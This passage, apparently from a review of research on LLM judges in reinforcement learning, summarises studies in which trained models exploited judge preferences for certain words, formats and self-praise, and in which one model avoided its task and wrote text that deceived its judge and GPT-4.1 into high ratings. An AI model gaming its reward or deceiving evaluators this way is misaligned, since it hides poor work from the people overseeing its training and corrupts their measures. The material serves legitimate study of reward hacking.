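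Rescaling the scores doesn't solve this. When Fan and colleagues used correct labels to equalize the gains for one judge, the share of answer groups it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because boosting a weakly detected criterion also boosts its noise. But they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so the experiment doesn't test hard requirements.

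A judge's fondness for a style acts like an unwritten criterion with its own fixed price. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added such preferences on purpose:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer contained a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. In training on instruction following, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words at about step 116, one for a specific format at step 301 and one for self-praise at step 478. Two of the eight combinations of bonus and dataset produced no exploitation. Exploitation began sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers early in training. By that logic, a model should quickly learn to exploit a judge's preference for confident explanations, since good answers often contain them. On a separate instruction-following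 test, the model scored 33.3 when trained without a bonus, 27.3 with the format bonus and 23.7 with the self-praise bonus.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and then used the small judges to train other models. Each judge gave an answer a single score from 0 to 9. With judges that didn't reason, most models eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge while GPT-OSS-120B rated them lower and lower. Using bigger non-reasoning judges delayed this but didn't prevent it.

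Giving a non-reasoning judge rubrics written by the larger model didn't prevent reward hacking either, although the judge's agreement with the larger judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect. A smaller reasoning judge agreed less, at 85.9, but the models trained with it earned high scores from the larger judge. Accuracy on a fixed test was therefore a poor predictor of how well a judge would work in training. Judges that reasoned only briefly led to more reward hacking than judges that reasoned longer.

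The high scores were misleading. When Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that the model consistently avoided the task and wrote text that deceived the judge into rating it highly. Rules against this behavior in the larger judge's prompt didn't stop it. The outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90 percent of the time.
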